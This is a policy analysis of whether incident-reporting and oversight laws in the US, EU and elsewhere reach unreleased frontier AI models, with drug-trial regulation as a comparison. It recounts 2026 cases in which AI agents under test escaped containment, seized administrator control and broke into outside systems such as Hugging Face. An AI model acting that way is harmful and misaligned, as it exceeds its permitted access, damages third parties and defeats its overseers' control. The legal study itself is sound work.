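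Enforcement also depends on the state learning that something is wrong. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The press reported the July incident quickly because the victim had noticed it, but would not have reported it if the agents had done the same damage inside OpenAI.

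### What federal law catches by accident

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) found no federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI, and no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A company that finds something alarming in a test may therefore have no clear obligation to tell the public. However, older laws written for other purposes apply to some incidents.

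Once a publicly traded company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors, it must disclose the incident within four business days. The rule did not apply to OpenAI in July because the company had not yet sold shares to the public. Google's parent company is publicly traded, but three break-ins by a model under test would not necessarily be material to investors in a company that size.

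All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain kinds of personal information leak. These laws apply whoever the intruder was, so they cover breaches by unreleased models too. But the duty generally falls on the company that held the data, and a company cannot notify its customers of a breach it doesn't know about. Neither of the victims that Anthropic managed to reach after the Irregular tests had noticed an intrusion.

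The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for misrepresenting its safeguards, and prosecutors could argue that a developer recklessly allowed its model to commit a crime. These powers may discourage companies from lying or being careless, but they do not require anyone to file a report.

The United States briefly required some developers to start reporting on models before release. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Companies developing the most capable models, or intending to, had to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the runs and the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed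 making this reporting a quarterly survey and adding training planned for the next six months.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposed rule was final. The rule would have covered a prototype above the threshold whether or not OpenAI planned to sell it, and no US rule has done that since. It did not cover incident reporting, so it would not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion. A later Trump order, which Mollenkamp described in June 2026, set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily.

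### The bills that would reach unreleased models

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan lead its sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The text is dated 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI's first public statement, but Obernolte and Trahan had published a draft in June.

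The bill largely follows SB 53 but fixes several of that law's weaknesses. Theft of weights and loss of control would count as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident would require no harm. The July intrusion would fit the ordinary meaning of "loss of control", although the bill does not define the term. A company would have to review a model's risks before any internal use, not just before using it "extensively". It would need the government's agreement to replace quarterly summaries with another schedule, whereas in California it need only give notice. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their internal use.

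Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. That starting point matters because companies can take weeks to establish exactly what happened, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on 25 June, before the intrusion. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, and the department would have 48 hours to report the most serious ones to congressional leaders. Attempts to evade human oversight would also have to be reported, PYMNTS adds. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* puts the maximum penalty at $2 million per violation,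 with each further day a separate offence. The Commerce Department would decide which models the law covered, so the law's effect on research prototypes would depend on rules that do not yet exist.

The table compares the deadlines using two dates from July. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found signs that agents had taken administrator control of the package manager. On 20 July, the company linked its models to the break-in at Hugging Face. The comparison assumes that each event was reportable and that the reporting period began that day.

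| Rule | Deadline | Report due, counting from 5 July | Report due, counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | 15 days | 20 July | 4 August |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | 12 July | 27 July |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 (from 2027); FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | 8 July | 23 July |

With a 72-hour deadline, the first report would have been due on the day the agents reached the internet again, three days before they broke into Hugging Face. The government would have known by then that agents were seizing control of systems at OpenAI. An official who read the report still might not have stopped anything, since OpenAI had patched the known flaw and believed it was safe to continue.

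The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", to which the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion apply. The July intrusion would therefore probably have been reportable but not grounds for shutting down the prototype. Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, and would require incident reports, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

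Several Senate proposals still tie their requirements to a model's release. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced a bill in July that would require government testing before deployment. Incident reporting would be voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). In September, Warner, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey tried to force a vote on another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the government before public release, according to Grube's *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (2026). Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent on 29 September, but the Republican Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*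 (2026).

This bill would have given the government an early look at Astra. If the duty applies only to models intended for public release, it would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage in July, which OpenAI has said it never intended to release. A company could also use a model internally for months before the duty began.

Schatz also joined a bipartisan group behind a disclosure bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Bernie Sanders's proposal goes much further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new agency had safety rules in place, and MeriTalk reports that the agency would then monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles. That would include models that never go on sale, but a pause is much harder to pass than a reporting requirement.

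Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue the order first and defend it afterwards. This matters for a model already in internal use, which could keep running during the court case under Anthropic's bill.

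### Could Congress override the state laws?

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override some state law. The June version of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The narrower July version would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as its targets. In return, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

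Senate negotiators spent September on a bill that would make companies responsible for designing safe products and would involve the courts if the government objected to a model (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Separately, a White House executive order of December 2025 threatens to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws, and Schatz has announced a bill to stop it from taking effect (Capitol Releases).

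ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups oppose a federal ceiling on state rules. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, they complained that companies "have not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They asked for independent examination of models before both internal and external deployment, and for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

The effect of a federal override on oversight of unreleased models depends on what replaces the state laws. The FRONTIER Act defines an incident much better than California's SB 53 does, so replacing SB 53 with it would probably improve oversight, provided the federal duties started promptly. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to 180 days to set up a reporting system, and reporting could lapse if the state duties ended before that system was ready. Replacing SB 53 with voluntary reporting, or with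 a duty that begins at release, would leave the authorities knowing less than they do now.

Companies reasonably complain about having to report one incident to several governments under different deadlines, but Congress could fix this without abolishing the state duties. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, as long as the federal rule is at least as strict.

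## Do European and other laws cover a model that is never put on the market?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of their most powerful models, sometimes before training has finished. No US law requires this. But most of the Act's duties begin when a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is never put on the market. On the usual reading, the Act did not cover the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Apollo Research argues that the Act can cover such a model once staff use it in their work. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the Commission may soon have to take a position, because it is reportedly preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic.

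### The scope of the Act and its exclusions

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of business, whether or not the company charges. The Act also covers AI systems, which are roughly models plus the software through which people or other programs use them. It applies when a company places a system on the market or puts it "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. Article 2 does not mention putting a *model* into service, and much of the legal argument comes from that omission.

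The Act excludes models and systems that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A prototype under test could therefore fall outside the law both because the Act excludes the testing and because the prototype may not count as a general-purpose model.

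The exclusion for testing does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The July intrusion fits this definition poorly, even though it reached Hugging Face's real servers, because OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test environment. A developer that deliberately gave a model under test open access to the internet would fit it better. But losing the exclusion might not give even that developer any duties, because the Act's detailed rules on real-world testing are for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants.

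### Recital 97 and internal use

The recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, help courts to interpret the law but cannot override it. Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, has something for both sides:

- If a developer builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.
- The duties for models do not apply to purely internal use, as long as that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.
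- Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

Recital 97 of the EU AI Act says that general-purpose models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. This sentence directly follows the exemption for internal use, which suggests that the drafters wanted to deny that exemption to the most powerful models. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, so "always" applies to practically every frontier model. But the recital then excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before market entry. The obligations may therefore cover a frontier model that does everyday work inside the company, but not the same model while it is being tested.

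A less powerful model could also lose the internal-use exemption. A developer might use it to write code for a commercial chatbot or to generate training data for the next one, and both uses are arguably essential to a product. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, so the company might struggle to argue that this use was not essential.

### Two weeks to notify the Commission

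A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the computation criterion, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total computation before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations, they should notify the Commission within two weeks.

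Suppose a developer plans to use 9 × 10²⁵ operations at a steady rate over 90 days. It will cross the threshold after

90 × (1 × 10²⁵) / (9 × 10²⁵) = 10 days

Since the developer knew the total before it started training, the notification is due within two weeks of the estimate, possibly before training begins. If the two weeks ran from day 10 instead, the notification would be due on day 24.

This is much earlier than anything California requires, but the notification contains very little. The developer gives its estimate of the computation, to two significant figures, and explains how it made the estimate. It doesn't have to describe what the model will do or who will use it. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk, and should then provide evidence about the model's capabilities. It can't use safeguards to support this argument, because the Commission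 considers that a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model and impose a fine, but it first has to find out that the model exists.

It is doubtful that a developer must notify the Commission of a model that will never go on sale. The duty falls on providers of general-purpose models, and the definition leaves out prototypes. A developer might therefore have to report a half-trained model that it plans to sell, but not a finished and stronger one that it does not plan to sell. The developer's plans can also change, and outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI's first description of its July prototype implied that it once meant to release the model. If it did, and planned to sell it in the EU, it probably had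 to notify the Commission during training. If it never meant to release the model, it probably did not have to.

### What the guidelines and the Code of Practice add

The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that ignores them is taking a risk.

The European Commission's guidelines are most useful for unannounced models because they treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. The model's lifecycle begins when that run starts, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk lasts throughout.

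This could bring some secret versions under the Act. The OpenAI model that gained administrator access to a research cluster in July came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training. If the two share a pretraining run, the Commission would regard them as one model, and selling Astra in the EU would put that model on the market. OpenAI would then be responsible for risks across the model's whole lifecycle, arguably including what happened in July. The main prototype could be covered in the same way if it came from the pretraining run behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two were about the same size, but that doesn't show they came from the same run. Whether the law treats a prototype as a released model may therefore depend on which pretraining run it came from, which only the developer knows.

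Companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Signatories can expect more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information than companies that don't sign.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, quotes several parts of the Code that seem to describe internal models. Signatories should assess risks during development as well as after release, and should continue to develop or use a model only if its risks are acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Under the Code, developers should also describe how they use a model to build, oversee or evaluate other models.

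These commitments help only if the Act covers the model. As Pistillo notes, whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company is a separate question from what a developer must do before releasing a covered model. The developer also sends its main safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, around the time it puts the model on the market, which never happens with a model kept inside the company.

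### The case that testing is exempt

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank cep followed the usual reading and concluded that the exclusion for testing applied to the July intrusion, because the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. The duty to report serious incidents falls on providers whose models are already on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers made a similar objection in October, when the AI Office began asking questions about the incidents.

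The plain text supports this reading. Article 2 refers in the same sentence to putting systems into service and placing models on the market, but it doesn't mention putting models into service. If legislators had wanted the Act to cover a model as soon as its developer began using it, they could have added a few words. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose, because requiring full paperwork for every exploratory version of a model would slow research, including safety research, for little benefit when most versions are never used.

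Even without the exclusion, the Act needs some ground to apply, and the most obvious one is missing if a company never places its model on the market. It therefore makes little difference to argue that the exclusion applies only before a model goes on the market and so cannot cover a permanent prototype.

The reading's real weakness is its result. The exclusion makes sense if a failed experiment stays in the laboratory, but OpenAI's did not.

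### Apollo's case for covering internal models

Pistillo starts with AI systems and finds four ways in which the Act could apply to one that only its developer uses:

1. The developer puts the system into service for its own use in the EU.
2. It places the system on the market by using it in its own business. An EU regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity broadly enough to include this.
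3. Staff in an EU office use the system, which makes the company a "deployer" located in the EU.
4. The company runs the system elsewhere, but staff in the EU use its output, such as research results.

The argument from own use is the strongest because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes the words "own use". Pistillo admits that stretching "placing on the market" to cover internal use would erase most of the difference between that term and "putting into service".

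The Act's important duties, such as assessing systemic risk and reporting serious incidents, apply to *models*, so it is not enough to show that the Act covers a *system*. Recital 97 treats a model as being on the market once the company puts a system containing it into service. A model doing useful work inside a company normally has tools and permissions, so it is part of a system. The European Commission's answers to common questions give this reading some support, explaining that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system.

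The exclusions remain, but Pistillo reads the one for testing as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On this reading, it no longer applies once staff are using the model.

The exclusion for scientific research is harder to apply, since developers use their best internal models for AI research. Pistillo points out that it covers only models built and used for the *sole* purpose of scientific research, and that recital 25 distinguishes this from research aimed at products. The memorandum draws an analogy with REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes developing the substance further and can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises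 would be scientific research, while using a model to improve the company's training methods would be product research.

The analogy is useful but shaky. Pistillo concedes that the Large Hadron Collider is plainly science, though it is hardly laboratory scale. Scientific research is also interpreted broadly in EU data-protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work. A general finding about how models learn may soon be used in a product. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises the memorandum, accepts that the Commission may define scientific research differently.

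Apollo also argues that legislators are unlikely to have wanted the Act to cover internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, because it would then regulate a company's weaker internal tools and ignore its most capable ones. But Pistillo acknowledges a possible explanation for such a gap: throughout the Act, the duties for general-purpose models are lighter than those for systems.

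This argument covers OpenAI's prototype in July only if three things are true. First, staff must have been using the prototype for real work before the test, since otherwise the test came before any deployment. OpenAI has said that a small number of staff used it, but not how they used it. Second, the use or its output must have reached the EU. Third, the purpose must have gone beyond scientific research. OpenAI had trained the prototype to persist at tasks and work with other agents, which looks like product development, although the company could reply that it never planned a product.

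| Model | If testing is exempt | On Apollo's reading |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prototype, if staff had only tested it | Not covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI's prototype, if staff already used it for work | Probably not covered | Covered, if the use or output reached the EU and the purpose was not only scientific |
| Anthropic's Model 2, in heavy internal use | Arguable, if its work is essential to a product | Covered, on the same conditions |
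| GPT-5.6 Sol, in the July test | Covered, because OpenAI already sold it in Europe | Covered |

Apollo's reading is fairly persuasive for a model in everyday use, like Model 2, but much weaker for a prototype that exists mainly to be tested. Apollo itself calls the question open.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

A provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words of the Act quoted by act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out, requires an incident that leads directly or indirectly to one of the following:

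- death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is broader than California's list, since it includes rights and has no billion-dollar threshold, but the July intrusion does not clearly fit it. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. The theft of credentials and private code might count as serious harm to property, and a leak of personal data might breach fundamental rights.

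The Code of Practice is clearer. It gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. If the five days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the break-in, the deadline would have been 25 July, ten days before California's.

Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Whether an incident must be reported can depend on which model happens to be involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had reporting duties for it. The exclusion for testing before market entry could not apply to Sol. If the unannounced prototype had done all the damage,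 OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

### What OpenAI reported

Herbosch and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September 2026) both confirm that OpenAI told the AI Office about Hugging Face. The Next Web describes a later filing as the first serious-incident report of the new enforcement era, but that era began on 2 August, so an earlier report on Hugging Face would not contradict this description. The evidence suggests OpenAI filed a formal report, although its date and contents are not public. Filing one would not mean OpenAI thought the law required it, since the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

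It is unclear whether OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed such a report, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not filed one. Both accounts seem to draw on the same remarks, in which Regnier warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Regnier may have been referring to the Hugging Face report and one outlet may have misunderstood him, but the Commission has not made a statement clear enough to settle the matter.

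In another case, independent researchers reported in September that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

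Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which would be defensible if the agents did no damage. But it means a company decides whether an incident was serious before the regulator sees the evidence, and in this case outsiders had to discover the incident first.

### The AI Office's first cases

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order a company to reduce a risk. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail.

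Some of these powers, such as ordering a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the market, are of little use against an unreleased model. Ordering the company to reduce the risk would help more, if the Act covers the model. The power to demand information may be the most useful. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the office can question them about how they manage risk and may learn how they contain their prototypes.

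The office has few people for this work. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the enforcing unit at 36 people in July. Christoph cites a recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030.

OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, Constantin writes, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the companies, but on 9 October she had told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Among other things,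 the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the cases could open that month or in January, and that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

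The sources also described a legal theory under which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory fits GPT-5.6 Sol well because the duty to assess a covered model's risks lasts for its whole lifecycle. It fits the prototype only if the Commission can tie the prototype to a model on the market or adopts a reading like Apollo's. The companies could also object that the incidents happened before the Commission had the power to fine them. If the Commission builds its cases on the released models, it could win them without deciding whether the Act covers the unreleased ones.

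### The UK, China and Australia

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

China's main rules in this area, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover a Chinese counterpart of OpenAI's prototype. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm if its public service could influence public opinion, but this too depends on offering the service. China's 2023 research ethics rules come closer to covering unreleased models, because they require outside experts to re-examine some AI projects at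 the research stage, including certain highly autonomous decision-making systems. Cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious incidents within hours, whether or not an AI model involved is on sale.

In the UK, developers choose whether to give AISI access to a model before release. In July 2024 the government promised to seek legislation that would place requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. A law aimed at development could have covered a model that never went on sale. Ordinary law still applies to accidents. Hacking is a crime, and an organisation that loses personal data may have to tell the data-protection regulator within 72 hours.

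In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing and record-keeping, and suggested applying them to general-purpose models. It announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, and in December it chose to rely on existing laws instead of the guardrails.

Those policies all predate the 2026 incidents, and governments may have changed course since. The Medicare case shows a gap in Australia's existing laws. The country's privacy law requires an organisation to report a leak of personal information that is likely to cause serious harm. Since OpenAI's agent apparently reached no personal records, that duty probably did not arise. If it had, Services Australia would have had to report the leak, although it did not know about the intrusion. OpenAI knew, but the duty would not have applied to it.

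## How are drugs overseen before they are licensed?

Drug regulators learn about a new drug before the first volunteer takes it, but the public may not hear of it until years later, if at all. In the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its plans and normally wait 30 days before testing a new drug on people. The FDA keeps the application confidential. Public registration of trials began decades after this confidential system, after companies and researchers had left important results unpublished. It covers fewer trials, and many sponsors (the companies, universities or others responsible for a trial) post their results late or never.

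### The application and the 30-day wait

Doctors may give an investigational drug to people in trials, but nobody may sell it yet. The US rules, in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, apply once a sponsor wants to test a drug on people. A company that works only with test tubes and animals doesn't have to apply, so a laboratory may study a compound for years without the FDA knowing about it.

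The application includes the results of animal tests, the overall research plan, and a detailed plan for each trial, called a protocol. If the FDA raises no objection within 30 days, the trial may begin without the agency's explicit approval. This keeps research moving, but it also means a trial goes ahead if a reviewer misses a problem.

An ethics committee, which US law calls an institutional review board, also reviews the trial. Unlike the FDA, the board must approve the trial before it can start. It considers whether the risks are reasonable and whether the consent form explains them properly. Its members must include at least one person who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution.

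Testing then usually goes through three phases. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 people and examines how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people, so the number taking the drug grows as researchers learn more about it.

A sponsor that wants to change the protocol during a trial, for example to raise the dose, must first submit the change to the FDA and get the board's approval, but it doesn't have to wait another 30 days. It may act at once to remove an immediate hazard and tell both bodies afterwards. The sponsor may not advertise the drug as safe or effective, and needs the FDA's written permission to charge for it.

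In September 2026 the FDA began a pilot programme to speed up first trials in humans. The programme pairs sponsors with qualified research institutions and lets them submit an application in parts, according to RAPS's *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*.

### Safety reports within 7 or 15 days

During a trial, the sponsor must report any reaction that is serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug. "Serious" includes death, a stay in hospital and lasting disability. "Unexpected" means that the drug's safety documents don't list the reaction, or list it only in a milder or less specific form.

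Whether the drug caused an event is the hardest part to judge, because people in trials are often already ill. Under the rules, a single case counts as evidence if the event is rare and drugs are well known to cause it, as with some liver injuries. If the event is common among such patients even without the drug, the sponsor has to compare groups. One heart attack among elderly heart patients shows little, but twelve in the group taking the drug and three in the group taking a placebo would be a reason to report.

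The sponsor has 15 calendar days to report after it determines that the information qualifies. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, it has 7 days from first receiving the information. Suppose a sponsor hears on 1 June that a volunteer has died unexpectedly, probably because of the drug. Its report is due by 8 June even if the investigation is unfinished. If the volunteer had been hospitalised instead and the sponsor took three weeks to decide that the case qualified, the report would be due about five weeks after the event. To limit such delays, the rules require sponsors to review safety information "promptly".

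A sponsor must also report safety findings from other sources, such as another company's animal tests that suggest a significant risk to people. It must send its 15-day reports to the FDA and to every investigator giving the drug. Filing a report isn't an admission that the drug caused the harm, so a company's lawyers have one less reason to hold it back.

The FDA can respond with a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend a trial, which it can issue by telephone. The sponsor cannot then recruit new patients, and those already taking the drug should normally stop. The trial can resume only when the FDA allows it. The agency can also end all trials under an application, immediately if the danger is serious enough. A sponsor's failure to report reactions is grounds for ending them.

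Once a year, the sponsor must also list everyone who died during the trials and everyone who dropped out in connection with a medical problem, whether or not anyone thinks the drug was responsible. These lists let the FDA look for patterns among cases that the sponsor did not think worth reporting individually.

### What the FDA keeps confidential

The FDA receives all this in confidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), it will not disclose even that an application exists unless someone has already made that public. The same wording was in force in January 2025, according to FindLaw. Competitors would benefit from knowing which compounds a company is testing, and sponsors may be more open with a regulator that keeps their information confidential.

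The FDA usually treats later applications to *sell* a drug as confidential too, but companies often announce those themselves. According to CSPI, a consumer group, FDA researchers found that companies had disclosed 222 of 249 such applications from 2010 to 2016, typically within a week. Companies have more reason to tell investors that a drug is close to market than to publicise one that made its first volunteers ill.

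The FDA recently began publishing, in real time, the rejection letters it sends to companies, including letters about drugs it had never approved. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, the agency paused these releases in April 2026, after a petition from a law firm. Eva Temkin, a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *Expert*, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke the agency's own regulations. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases still appeared to be on hold in November.

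### Lorcainide and paroxetine

Confidential reporting lets a regulator stop a dangerous trial, but it doesn't tell other doctors and researchers what the trial found. In 1980, British researchers gave 95 people with known or suspected heart attacks either a placebo or lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Nine people on lorcainide died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers, Cowley and colleagues, did not publish the result until 1993, in the *International Journal of Cardiology*. They explained that they had thought the difference was due to chance, and that the company had then abandoned the drug for commercial reasons.

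Chance was not a very good explanation. The two groups were about the same size, so if lorcainide made no difference, each death was equally likely to fall in either group. The probability that at least nine of the ten would fall in the lorcainide group was

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1%

Doctors meanwhile prescribed similar drugs to many people who had survived heart attacks, on the theory that suppressing irregular beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large US study, eventually tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Cowley and colleagues thought their trial might have given an early warning. Ten deaths in a small trial of a different drug would have been a good reason to start the larger trial sooner, even if they might not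 have changed many prescriptions.

If nine patients given a drug in a trial died, against one in the comparison group, today's US safety rules would probably require the sponsor to tell the FDA, but they would not require it to tell companies testing similar drugs.

GlaxoSmithKline sold the antidepressant paroxetine to adults, under the name Paxil in the US. In Study 329, researchers gave 275 adolescents with major depression either paroxetine, a placebo or an older antidepressant. Paroxetine did not do significantly better than placebo on either of the two main outcomes named in the protocol. Keller and colleagues nevertheless concluded in 2001 that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents, relying largely on other measures.

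Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis of the original data in the *BMJ* in 2015. Scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among those on paroxetine than the 2001 paper had made apparent.

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GlaxoSmithKline for fraud in June 2004, accusing it of hiding what it knew about paroxetine in young people. The company had run at least five trials in children and adolescents and published only Study 329. An internal memo from 1998 had warned that it would be "commercially unacceptable" to state that the drug had not been shown to work in this group. The company settled in August 2004 without admitting wrongdoing. It paid $2.5 million and agreed to post summaries of its trials online.

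British investigators spent more than four years considering whether GlaxoSmithKline had broken the law by not giving them its safety data on paroxetine sooner. The drug was licensed for adults but not for children. In 2008 the investigators decided against prosecution because the law at the time did not clearly require a company to report on trials outside a drug's licensed uses.

### How registration became compulsory

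If a sponsor has to enter a trial in a public register before it begins, outsiders can later see whether its results are missing. If the entry names the main outcome, they can also see whether the published paper has replaced it with a more favourable one.

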